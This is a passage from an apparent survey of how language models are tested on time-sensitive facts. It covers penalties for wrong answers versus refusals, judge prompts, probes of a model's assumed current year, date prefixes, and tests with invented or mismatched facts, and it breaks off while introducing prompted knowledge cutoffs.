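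In the easy set, u was 12.4%, so answering scores higher than refusing once c exceeds 7%. At u = 50%, c must exceed 50%, though partial credit lowers that threshold somewhat. This fits the results, in which the model rarely refused at u = 12.4% and refused every question when the researchers raised u to 50%.

Benchmarks create similar incentives. Give a correct answer 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −λ. A model with chance c of being right then gains by answering if

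c > λ / (1 + λ)

Ordinary accuracy sets λ to 0, so guessing never lowers the score. With λ = 1 a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 3 only if it is more than 75% sure.

A stale answer should usually lose more points than a refusal, because it looks plausible and gives the user no reason to check. If the model adds a date, as in "Columbus, as of March 2025", the user gets a useful fact and a warning, so it should score higher than "Columbus" alone. A refusal should count as a miss when the prompt contains the answer, but not when the model has no search tool and its training cutoff precedes the trade.

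The penalty for wrong answers can change a ranking. In Nicolaysen's first run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 40.2% of the legal questions correctly, compared with 46.7% for Opus 5.5. But 12.4% of Sonnet's responses contained no readable answer, compared with 0.5% for Opus. Among readable answers, their accuracy was similar, at 45.9% for Sonnet and 46.9% for Opus. If all the unreadable responses were refusals, Sonnet would rank above Opus when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded about 1.2 points.

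Nicolaysen puts refusals and badly formatted answers in the same class. That class held 94% of Claude Haiku 4.5's responses, but the figure doesn't show how many were refusals. Refusals need their own label, as in the *HoH* judge prompt, which sorts responses into "Correct", "Unsure" and "Harmful".

### What to tell a judge model

A judge model has its own training cutoff. If its training data include Harris joining Boston and its prompt omits the query timestamp, it may mark "Columbus" wrong for March 2025. The prompt should therefore contain the query timestamp, the reference time if the question uses an offset, and the reference answer with its aliases and validity interval. It should also include the instruction Hu and colleagues gave not to replace the reference with newer facts. If the judge has to label misses as stale, the prompt should include the earlier answers too.

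Some judges still don't follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and had thirteen judges grade by them. The judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference. On FreshQA questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, but only from 98.0% to 89.6% when it was a plausible wrong answer. The plausible replacements are a better guide to dated references, since a reference such as a former team is a plausible answer. A more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss on random replacements from 32.8 points to 21.5.

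GPT-5 lost at most 2.4 points on the same questions. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that stronger models could be more biased as judges, but it extrapolates from how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in general. The GPT-5 result is more direct evidence to the contrary because it comes from testing the model as a judge.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested how well LLM judges check whether a cited document was still in force on a given date. They used 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. For each wrong answer they made a date control, the same answer with an earlier date that makes the citation correct. A judge got credit for catching an error only if it gave the right reason, that the document had been replaced. In a pilot, a 32-billion-parameter open model flagged almost every old citation whatever the date, so without the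 controls it would have looked like an excellent judge. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged none of the 48 controls.

The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record that the judges consulted, so that it listed those replaced documents as "in force". The judges could still see both documents' titles, dates and summaries. Of the 24 affected errors, Gemini caught 23 without any record but only 1 with the faulty one, while GPT-5.5 caught 23 without a record and 9 with the faulty one. When warned that the record might be incomplete, Gemini caught 22 and GPT-5.5 caught 23, but false alarms on documents still in force also returned. A judge given an outdated validity interval from Wikidata may well accept a stale answer in the same way, so its prompt should include a warning that the dates may be incomplete.

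Testers can also give the judge less to decide. In the customs-law test by Sobhani and colleagues, each judge receives the question's scenario, context and time anchor and answers fixed yes/no questions about the response. A program then computes the mark from those answers. The same division would suit questions like the one about Harris, with the judge identifying the team and dates in a response and the program checking whether start ≤ t < end.

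### Two models and three teams

Suppose a tester asks for Harris's team as of the first of every month from January 2024 to December 2026. Of the 36 timestamps, 8 fall in his time at Montreal, 10 at Columbus and 18 at Boston. One model always gives the latest team it knows, which is Boston. A second uses the timestamp to choose the team. The third, shown in the last row, also uses the timestamp but makes four mistakes near the dates of the moves.

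| Model | Montreal (8) | Columbus (10) | Boston (18) | All 36 | Average of the three periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "Boston" | 0 | 0 | 18 | 50% | 33% |
| Uses the timestamp | 8 | 10 | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Uses the timestamp, with four mistakes | 7 | 9 | 16 | 89% | 89% |

If the tester uses only the 18 most recent timestamps, the first two models tie at 100%. The model with four mistakes scores 89%, so it looks worse than the model that ignores dates.

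The scores for each period separate them. Another advantage of averaging the three periods is that a model that always names the same one of the three teams scores 33% however the tester spreads the timestamps. The overall score still depends on which dates the tester chooses.

The error labels help explain the scores. All 18 misses by the "Boston" model are anachronistic. A model with a March 2025 cutoff that always answers "Columbus" would have 8 anachronistic misses and 18 stale ones. The four mistakes in the last row could be "Columbus" on 1 August 2024, "Montreal" on 1 September 2024, and "Columbus" on 1 July and 1 August 2025. The first is anachronistic and the other three are stale, but all four are within about a month of a move. This suggests that the model uses the timestamp but is imprecise about when the moves happened.

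Unchanging facts can hide most of the difference. Suppose a test covers 100 players, of whom 80 stayed at one club throughout and 20 had careers like Harris's. A model that always gives the latest team scores 100% on the 80, 50% on the 20, and 90% overall. To expose the error, the tester can score the 20 by period or count how many answers change correctly between two dates.

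## Probes of the year a model assumes

Every test described so far marks answers against a date, even if that date is only the day of the run. Testers can also leave the date out and ask which date the answers fit. Suppose a model gets the Harris question with no timestamp and answers "Montreal". That fits any day of his time there, so one answer reveals little. With thousands of fast-changing questions, though, a tester can mark the same undated answers against the facts of each year in turn and see which year scores best:

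default year = the year y with the highest average F1 between m(q) and A(q, y)

m(q) is the model's undated answer to question q, and the average is over all the questions. The result describes the answers as a whole, and a model may well use 2016 facts for one question and 2022 facts for another.

### Answers that fit 2019

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, built the question set TAQA for this purpose. It has 20,148 questions, such as "Which team won the UEFA Europa League?", each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They collected Wikipedia tables with a date column, had GPT-4 write questions about the other columns, and took each year's answer from the table. In a manual check, 185 of 200 questions and their answers were correct. The average question has 15.6 different answers, compared with 3.3 in TempLAMA, so a model's answer usually fits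 only a year or two.

Llama 2 70B has a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers to undated questions matched 2019 best. Its F1 was 17.2 out of 100 against the correct answers for 2022, and 55.9 when each answer was scored against its best-matching year. The second score is inflated because F1 gives credit for shared words and the scorer picks the closest of about 17 answers.

The first figure could be low because the model never learned many of the 2022 answers. To test this, the researchers tried to make it use its newest facts, by prompting and by fine-tuning (further training on examples). Each prompt began with five worked examples.

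| Method | F1, answers for 2022 | F1, best-matching year |
|---|---|---|
| Examples about unchanging facts, no date | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| The same examples, each with "as of year 2022" | 24.4 | 52.8 |
| Examples with 2022 answers, no date | 27.6 | 53.6 |
| Examples with 2022 answers and the date | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 questions with 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the latest answer the model could produce | 25.7 | 57.9 |

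Llama 2 had learned many 2022 answers that it didn't give by default. Fine-tuning raised its 2022 score by 62%, but prompting did almost as well. After fine-tuning, the user no longer needs to include a date or examples in the prompt.

The third row shows a problem for undated tests. Five examples with 2022 answers shifted the model's answers as far as the same examples with the year attached, so worked examples can imply a year even when the prompt contains no date. Ordinary training data can have a similar effect. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Natural Questions, a dataset published in 2019, its answers moved towards 2017.

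Fine-tuning could also make the model answer as of an earlier year. Training on 2010 answers raised its score for 2010 to 2.8 times the original. The easiest year to target was 2019, and even 2010 was easier than 2022 or 2023. The researchers suspect this is because the training data contained too little text about the last few years.

Models' undated predictions of public opinion also often match an older year best. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) asked six models to predict how people in a given country would answer a survey question, then compared each undated prediction with the real results from every year of the survey. The newest year was the closest match in only 46% to 48% of cases. This is weaker evidence that models default to older years than it seems, because when a question has four survey years, three of the results it can match are older ones. Naming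 the year improved 20% to 44% of the predictions, made a similar share worse, and left the average about the same. It helped consistently only for older years in countries where opinion had changed a lot.

### Old pages in new training data

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found a likely reason why a model trained on text up to 2022 would answer for 2019. A model's reported cutoff is the date its developer publishes. Its effective cutoff for a given source, such as Wikipedia, is the date of the version of that source that the model matches most closely, which can be earlier than the reported cutoff.

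To measure a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and computed the model's perplexity on each version. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity.

The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia pages in that data were versions from before 2023. Most of these older versions came from web crawls, since a crawl made in 2023 still picks up pages copied from Wikipedia years earlier. The filters used to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in spacing or footnote numbers.

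Repetition can also move a model's effective cutoff toward the date of the repeated text. The Pile, an older collection of training text, contains its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it sharply matched that month. A version of one of these models trained without the duplicates had an earlier effective cutoff. For New York Times articles, which don't have successive versions, the effective and reported cutoffs agreed.

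Old pages therefore help explain why the most frequent answer in the training data, perhaps Montreal for Harris, can differ from the latest one. They would also explain why a model's default year falls before its cutoff, although perplexity measures how well a model predicts a page's wording, not which answers it gives.

### The year in the grammar

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Stanford researchers measured the assumed present without using any facts. They gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and looked at the probabilities of the next word. If the likeliest continuation is "was" or "were", the model is treating 1960 as past. For each year y they added up

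p_y(past) = P(was) + P(were)

p_y(future) = P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

and defined the associative current year as the first y for which p_y(past) < p_y(future). Present and future verbs count together because English often uses the present tense for both.

The probe covered 13 base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions. The associative year differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It matched for four models, was one or two years early for eight, and was a year late for one. Adding a month to the prompt ("In 2023 May there") reduced the average error only to 0.75 years, mostly because one model didn't switch tense until January 2029.

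The researchers compare this with the Wikipedia method, which missed the cutoff by 2.71 years on average. As a contest that isn't quite fair, because Cheng and colleagues set out to show that the effective cutoff differs from the reported one. The two measurements are more interesting side by side:

| Model | Training data ends | Best-matching Wikipedia version | Tense switches |
|---|---|---|---|
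| OLMo 7B | early 2023 | early 2020 | 2022 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

Llama 3.1 8B thus switches tense in 2022 and matches the Wikipedia of 2019, so its "assumed year" depends on what the tester measures.

The tense comes from word statistics in the training text. OLMo 2's developers trained it in two stages and published the data, so the researchers could count how often each verb followed phrases like "In 2021 there". In these counts, the tense switches at 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The models' switch also moved later between the stages, from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one.

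### The year a model states

The second probe is to ask the model what year it is. The model's declarative current year is the average of its answers to ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?", rounded to a whole year. A chatbot that says it is still last year has the wrong declarative current year.

Base models hardly assume any particular year. The smaller OLMo 2 model gave years that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time. Repeating the fine-tuning without any examples that contained a number of 1000 or more made the model settle on 2021. Adding a constant to all the years in the data shifted its answer by the same amount, give or take a year. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model to give a consistent answer, and the dates in the examples largely determine which year it gives.

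The two years also seem to depend on different parts of the model. In the larger OLMo 2 model, the researchers found a single direction in the internal activations that controls the tense. Copying the value along this direction from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another changed the verb accordingly. They found no consistent location for the stated year, and the parts that mattered varied with the wording of the question.

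### Changing one year without the other

If a model had a single idea of the present, changing it in one place would change it everywhere. The researchers tested this on the smaller OLMo 2 model in four ways. They put "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, after fine-tuning the model with a prompt of that kind. They fine-tuned separate models on the year-shifted data, with no date in the prompt. They also edited the model's weights, once to change the stated year and once to change the link between years and tenses. Each table cell gives the stated year, then the year in which the tense switches.

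| Target year | System prompt | Year-shifted fine-tuning | Edit to the stated year | Edit to the tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
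| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Across the 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, the system prompt made the stated year match the target exactly 94.6% of the time and the associative year 1.7% of the time. The tense never switched outside 2019 to 2030, whatever date the prompt gave.

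Year-shifted fine-tuning did better at moving the switch for 2041 and 2058, bringing it within one and eight years of the target, but the tenses fitted the target poorly over the whole range of years. The two models had cross-entropies of 1.24 and 1.52, where zero is a perfect fit and a model that gave both tenses equal probability for every year would score 0.69. The edit to the tense was the only method that produced a good fit, at 0.10 or less for every target, but it left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

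The 94.6% and 1.7% come from one model with a billion parameters. Results varied widely among nine newer open models. Qwen 3.5 4B stated the prompted year every time but changed its tense to match in only 0.6% of cases. The 27-billion-parameter version also stated the year every time, and its tense matched in 53.3% of cases. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Gemma 3 27B stated the right year only 30% of the time, far less often than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

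The target years are also much more unusual than the dates models get in use. A deployed model usually gets a date a year or two after its training cutoff, and few people need one to assume that it is 1988 or 2223.

### Eighteen "most recent" facts

The same researchers tried a probe that is closer to question answering. They picked 18 titles and events that recur, such as the host city of the latest Winter Olympics, the latest Nobel laureates and the most recently appointed British prime minister, and worded each question three ways. Each answer implies a range of years. For example, naming PyeongChang as the latest Winter Olympics host implies a date between the 2018 Games and the 2022 Beijing Games.

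One study tested two sizes of OLMo 2, before and after fine-tuning, and counted an answer as current if it was correct for 2023, when the training data ends.

| | Current | Real but older | Invalid | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 4% | 81% | 15% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned models | 25% | 16% | 5% | 54% |

The researchers conclude that factual recall is an unreliable way to find a model's current year. The base models switched tense in 2023 and 2024, almost exactly at their cutoff, but when asked for the most recent winner, they named an older one four times out of five. The year at which a model switches tense is therefore a poor predictor of the year its answers come from.

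These models are small, and some of the older answers must reflect gaps in what they learned. For example, the Nobel laureates of October 2023 can't have appeared in much text before a December 2023 cutoff.

### Does the answer follow the date?

The tense results suggest that a model can repeat the query timestamp correctly and still treat another year as the present. But they only show which verb the model puts after "In 2025 there", so the inference needs to be tested with questions, such as one about Harris.

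Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata and compared the probabilities that four small base models gave to the older and newer names. With no date in the question, the models gave the older name the higher probability in 53% to 54% of cases. The researchers then kept only the changes for which the newer name was reasonably probable once the question began with "As of" and a suitable date. Between 4.1% and 10.3% of these were clear conflicts, in which the older name was more probable without a date and the newer name was more probable with one. A one-line date prefix recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. That rate is partly a result of how the cases were selected, because a case counted as a conflict only if a date had already made the newer name more probable.

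So a date can make a model give a newer fact than it otherwise would, but in these small models this happens in a minority of cases. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested much stronger models on a single large change. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34, which put thousands of communes and city wards into a new province on the same day. The test asked 67 models which province a given ward is in. Twenty models counted as knowing about the reform because they named the new province for at least half of the affected wards when the question mentioned the reorganization.

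When the question had no date, 14 of those 20 models named only the new province for at most 11% of the wards. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised that share to 100% for six of the 20, but Claude Haiku 5.5 reached only 20%.

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of a model that states the correct date but answers as if it were earlier. The service used to access it evidently supplied the date, because the model gave the correct one in all seven checks. It still answered every undated question with only the old province. GPT-6 Luna checked a clock on 29% of the questions and gave the old province each time it did.

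The researchers also compared putting the date in the system prompt with putting it in the question. When the system prompt included "Today is" and the date, and reasoning (the steps a model works through before answering) was off, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of wards. With reasoning on, GPT-6 and Kimi K3 still did so for 70% to 78% of wards. When the question included "as of" and the date, and reasoning was on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

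The inference therefore holds for question answering in many recent models, but there are possible explanations other than a wrong assumption about the current date. The system prompt supplies only the time of asking, Lauriola's u, and the model still has to infer that a question with no time word is about u. An "as of" phrase removes that step. Many of these questions also named a district that the reform had abolished, so a model might reasonably have interpreted them as about the old map.

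Phan and Nguyen checked this by asking about wards under their new names, without the old district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first for 85% to 93% of wards. They returned to the old province when given old-style addresses, but adding the word "currently" corrected this. These two models seem to have a roughly correct estimate of the present date but to misinterpret which time the question refers to. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the old province for 82% of the new ward names that had also existed before the reform, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for 49%. A default year before the reform better explains their answers.

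Adding a date to a question can also make answers less accurate. It lowered the accuracy of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 by about 20 points on wards whose province had not changed, because the models moved some of these wards into a neighbouring province. A tester who asks only about facts that changed would miss this.

These results cover one reform in one country. The comparison of date positions used only 80 wards and single runs, and the researchers designed it after seeing their first results. But the variation they saw between repeated runs, up to 10 points, is too small to explain the gaps between positions, which are often 50 points or more.

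A prompt that the tester left undated may still contain a date, because chat templates, which format a conversation before the model reads it, often insert one. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), five of the six templates examined take the date from the host computer's clock, and *Dating the Model* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model that reported the current date although its system prompt was empty. An inserted date can have a large effect on the measured default. Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta, gave the new province alone for 55% of wards when its template inserted its cutoff and the day's date, and for 9% when the researchers removed those lines.

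## Experiments that separate reasoning from remembered facts

In the Vietnamese test, some models gave the newer fact only when the question contained a date. Even then, a right answer doesn't show whether a model reasoned from the date, remembered the fact or copied it from the prompt. Researchers can block memory and copying by changing the year in the question, inventing the facts, supplying a page from the wrong period, or telling the model to forget everything after a certain day.

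Some evidence suggests that ordinary scores mostly reflect memory. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate the questions in nine time-reasoning datasets on 18 kinds of demand, such as logic, calculation and everyday knowledge. They then trained six open models on selected questions. Whichever questions they chose, the models improved most on items that call for knowledge or reading comprehension. Training on one dataset raised the score on that dataset by 6.8 to 23.1 points but changed scores on a different benchmark by only −3.2 to +1.1. Extra training in logic and calculation, on material unrelated to time, improved both skills but left accuracy on the time questions almost unchanged. These models had at most 12 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model gained 3.7 points in one such transfer, so larger models may transfer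 more of what they learn.

### Changing the year in the question

Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, asked Mistral 7B, a small open model, who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, then repeated the question for 1995, 2010 and 1970. The model answered "Nawaz Sharif" every time, which is correct only for 1992. The answer is Benazir Bhutto for 1995 and Yousaf Raza Gilani for 2010. Pakistan was under martial law in 1970 and had no prime minister, so a good answer would reject the question.

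The researchers built eight tests around this idea and ran them on six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4, without search or documents.

| Test | What the model has to handle | Result across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Relative time | "69 years ago" in place of "in 1954" | Lost 28% to 50% of its correct answers |
| Removal | The same question without the year | Lost 40% to 49% |
| Year shift | A year that is wrong by 1, 5 or 10 | Original answer 44% to 70% rarer at ten years |
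| Reversal | "When did she win it?" in place of "What did she win in 2008?" | Lost 47% to 68% |
| Position | The year at the start of the question | Gained 1% to 5% |
| Fact checking | A dated claim that is true, false or disputed | 31% to 53% right |
| Dating | The date of a known event | 53% to 77% right to the year, 13% to 56% to the day |
| Ordering | Two events a century apart | 49% to 87% right, where guessing gives 50% |

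Wallat and colleagues seem to have marked the shifted questions against the original answers, which gives a rough estimate of how often an answer stayed the same when the year changed, though they don't count this directly. GPT-4 answered 43.1% of the original questions correctly and still gave the original answer to 13.3% when the year was off by ten. For Jamba 1.5, an open model, the figures were 38.5% and 21.7%. After the ten-year shift, then, GPT-4 gave the original answer about 30% as often as before, and Jamba 56% as often.

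This estimate misses wrong answers that stayed the same, and it counts some facts that lasted ten years. The table may also contain a copying mistake, because the scores for shifts of one year and ten years are identical for five of the six models and differ by 0.1 for the other.

A model that ignored the year would give the original answer equally often with a wrong year and with no year. GPT-4 gave the original answer to 23.0% of questions with no year and 13.3% of questions with a year that was ten years off, so the wrong year made it less likely to give that answer. Jamba's figures were 23.3% and 21.7%, as expected from a model that mostly ignores the year.

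The prompts contained no documents, so the models could not have copied their answers from them. Shifting the year also exposes a model that repeats one fact whatever the date, but not one that has memorized a separate answer for each year. The relative-time test is better at detecting that kind of memorization, because the training text is unlikely to pair "69 years ago" with the right prize. All the models could say which year was five years ago, but they got many more answers wrong when they had to combine that step with recall. Reversing the question is a similar test. In one example, a model said that Yoichiro Nambu's 2008 award was the Nobel Prize in Physics, but when asked when he received that prize, it replied that he never did.

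The questions in the relative-time, removal, year-shift and position tests come from a newspaper archive and keep ordinary wording, which is an advantage over invented material. But shifting the year can produce a question with no answer. If "What prize did Hemingway win in 1954?" is changed to ask about 1953, the answer is the Pulitzer, but if it is changed to 1944, there is probably no answer. Year-shift tests therefore need an answer key for the new years, or at least a label for questions that have no answer.

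The scores are out of date because the models date from 2024 or earlier, but the method can still be useful to anyone running a current system because it needs no answer key. Wallat and colleagues compared a model's answers to a question and four rewordings of it. The amount of agreement was 14.9% better than guessing at predicting whether the first answer was right.

### Facts that no model could have learned

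A model cannot answer from memory when the facts are invented. In *UnSeenTimeQA*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2024) began by using invented facts to check older benchmarks, including TimeQA. They gave GPT-4 each question with its original article, then with an article that replaced the correct club with an invented one, and finally with the player also invented in both the article and the question. For example, "Where did Leo Messi play in 2010?" became a question about "Teo Tsiuri".

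With the original article, GPT-4 got 66% to 80% right, depending on the dataset. With the player and the club both invented, it got 32% to 46%, about the same as with no article (35% to 44%). Accuracy therefore fell by 28 to 39 points when the names became unfamiliar. Uddin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was answering from memory instead of reasoning. The similar scores with invented names and with no article don't support that, because GPT-4 couldn't have memorized anything about Teo Tsiuri, the invented player, and must have found those answers in the article.

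Some of that loss may come from the editing. The software replaced only exact matches of a name, so an article could still contain "Messi" in places, although the researchers found few such cases when they checked by hand. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in a more careful experiment, *MemoReason*. They took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten fictitious versions of every article with new names, numbers and dates. Written rules kept each version coherent, for example by preserving the order of events, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking the material.

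All nine models did worse on the fictitious articles when the question was about time and the new details changed its answer, with scores falling by 2.6 to 15.6 points. The drop was statistically significant for five of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lost 6.7 points. Yet very few of the mistakes were remembered answers, since only 0.4% to 3.9% of each model's wrong answers to the fictitious time questions matched the real-world answer.

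So familiar names make a text easier to work with, even when the model doesn't simply recall the answer. The effect isn't specific to time: GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model, lost 7.4 points on time questions and 7.8 on questions that only required finding a statement in the text. A tester who compares real and invented facts should therefore expect a gap of a few points that has nothing to do with dates. More reasoning didn't close the gap for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, which had a gap across all questions of 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at medium and high.

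UnSeenTimeQA's own questions are about deliveries. Each one comes with a list of 25 to 33 events in which trucks and aeroplanes move packages between places, and the model has to say where a package is at a certain time. A package's location has a validity interval, just as a player's club does, so this is the Harris question with hours in place of years. There are three types:

- Static-time questions give the time, as in "Where is package p2 at 9:47 PM?"
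- Relative-time questions give an offset, as in "2 hours before 12:36 AM".
- Hypothetical-time questions change the schedule. In one, a truck drives from 10:34 to 11:13 PM, and the question asks where a package is at 11:41 if an earlier loading is delayed by 42 minutes. The drive then lasts from 11:16 to 11:55, so the package is still in the truck.

The researchers also varied how much the text reveals about time. The table gives the average percent accuracy over the three types. The human scores come from three people who answered only 15 questions per level.

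| Times stated in the text | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each event | 93.7 | 92.6 | 100 |
| Start and duration | 92.9 | 89.9 | 100 |
| Duration only, one event at a time | 49.8 | 38.4 | 93.3 |
| Duration only, some events simultaneous | 42.9 | 39.7 | 84.4 |

Because the deliveries are invented, the model can't answer from remembered facts at any level. Only the last two rows fully rule out copying, because the text there doesn't give the clock times and the model has to add up durations. Accuracy also fell sharply in those rows, but not all the errors were failures to understand time. In a sample of GPT-4o's mistakes on the one-at-a-time schedules, 60% came from leaving out an event. When events overlapped, 70% came from treating simultaneous events as consecutive, which is an error about time.

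This design makes the test much less realistic. Every schedule fits within 24 hours, the sentences come from templates, and the model doesn't have to recall any facts. A model could get a perfect score and still name the wrong team for Harris because it doesn't know when he moved.

Current systems would probably beat these scores. *Test of Time*, another benchmark with anonymous names, gives hundreds of dated facts with each question. According to *REMem* (2026), GPT-5-chat did worse than the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini when it had to read the whole list, but an agent that used GPT-5-chat to look up the relevant facts reached 99.0% exact match. Strong models already handle the short invented records of Oh and colleagues, so keeping track of many facts at once seems to be what remains hard. Measuring that requires a test with adjustable difficulty. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for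 LRMs* (2026) describes a generator that makes new problems on a difficulty scale from 10, for simple chains of "before" and "after", to 185, for large networks of events.

### A moving "now"

An invented timeline also lets a tester change the current date without the model's assumed year interfering. Zhang and Rayz (2025), in *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference*, took timelines from TimeQA and replaced the names and events with placeholders but kept the dates. They then told the model that the current time was, for example, 1905, and asked how close an event was to it on a scale from 0 to 1. They obtained 19,448 pairs of an event and a current time by moving "now" along each timeline.

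All four models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave their highest ratings to events at the stated present. Within about 50 years, the ratings declined gradually towards the past and more steeply towards the future. Beyond that, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini gave erratic ratings and sometimes rated very distant events as close. Randomizing the dates for one model while keeping the events in order did not change the pattern within 50 years, which suggests that the model used the dates in the text rather than a remembered article.

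The design prevents models from recalling the answer, and they can't copy it because the text contains no ratings. But a model can do well by subtracting one year from the other, without representing whether the event has happened yet. The ratings also have no reference answer, so a low rating for a distant event isn't a mistake. Zhang and Rayz nevertheless interpret the decline in ratings as weaker understanding. They conclude from one version of the scale that models handle the near past better than the near future, and from another, which runs from −1 to 1, that models handle the near future better than the past. A question with a right answer, such as whether the event is over, would have given clearer evidence and been closer to what users need, since few people ask for closeness ratings.

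### Pages and dates that do not match

Real facts are still necessary to find out what happens when memory and the prompt disagree. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveBench*, built questions about countries, companies, athletes and organizations from Wikidata, with 31 December 2024 as the present. They measure five abilities:

| Dimension | Task | GPT-4o, exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Recall who held a position on a date, or over a period | 72.0 and 75.8 |
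| Awareness | Answer a dated question beside a paragraph with a newer fact, or an older one | 57.3 and 61.8 |
| Trustworthiness | Reply "Unknown" for a date before the first record, or in 2050 | 98.2 and 99.4 |
| Understanding | Recall a fact for a period given by its dates, or by an event | 79.7 and 75.0 |
| Reasoning | Put two facts in order, or add days to a date and name the next holder | 95.1 and 44.7 |

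In one example of the last task, George W. Bush is president on 11 July 2007 and the question is who holds the office 2,130 days later. The target date is 10 May 2013, so the answer is Barack Obama. When the researchers gave the interval in years, GPT-4o's score rose from 44.7% to 59.6%, so part of the difficulty was converting days to years.

For the awareness tests, GPT-4o wrote a paragraph about the wrong holder of a position. For a question about 2007, the paragraph might describe Donald Trump's election in 2024. For a question about the present, it described an earlier holder. The next table compares scores with and without these paragraphs.

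| Model | Past date, no paragraph | Past date, newer fact supplied | Present date, no paragraph | Present date, older fact supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 61.2 | 68.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.5 | 26.6 | 54.7 | 38.8 |
| Phi-4 | 47.8 | 10.0 | 51.0 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4 | 10.8 | 53.1 | 42.1 |

Zhu and colleagues infer that models notice outdated text more readily than text from after the question's date, but the difference could also arise because models repeat the newest fact they know. When the question asks about a past date and the paragraph is newer, copying the paragraph and repeating the newest fact both give the same wrong name. When the question asks about the present and the paragraph is older, copying gives a wrong answer but repeating the newest fact gives the right one. The newer paragraph is therefore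 the better test, because both shortcuts fail on it.

Neither version detects a model that ignores the paragraph and answers from a memorized list of holders and dates. The models did use the dates in the paragraphs, though. When the researchers deleted those dates, GPT-4o gave the paragraph's answer 39.6% of the time, up from 14.6%, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 21.3% of the time, up from 3.0%.

The paragraphs are more misleading than most search results. When a search tool supplied Wikipedia passages instead, GPT-4o's accuracy for past dates fell only to 63.6%, partly because many passages were irrelevant and easy to ignore.

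The rate of "Unknown" replies for impossible dates varied a lot by model and date. Phi-4 replied "Unknown" 22% of the time for a date before the first record and 96% of the time for 2050, while the rates for Llama 3 8B were 62% and 2%. The year 2050 is an easy case for any model that uses the date, since it is clearly in the future. A date a few months after the training cutoff would be much more common in use, and harder because the model would have to account for the chance that its latest fact has expired.

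### Telling a model to forget

A model can answer a question about a past date even if it knows what came later. For example, a model that knows Harris joined Boston in July 2025 can still say that he played for Columbus in September 2024. But if a forecasting test dated September 2024 asks whether he will leave Columbus within a year, the model must not use its knowledge of the move. Testers often want to use past events for forecasting because the outcomes are already known, so they tell the model to behave as if its training had ended earlier, which researchers call a prompted knowledge cutoff.

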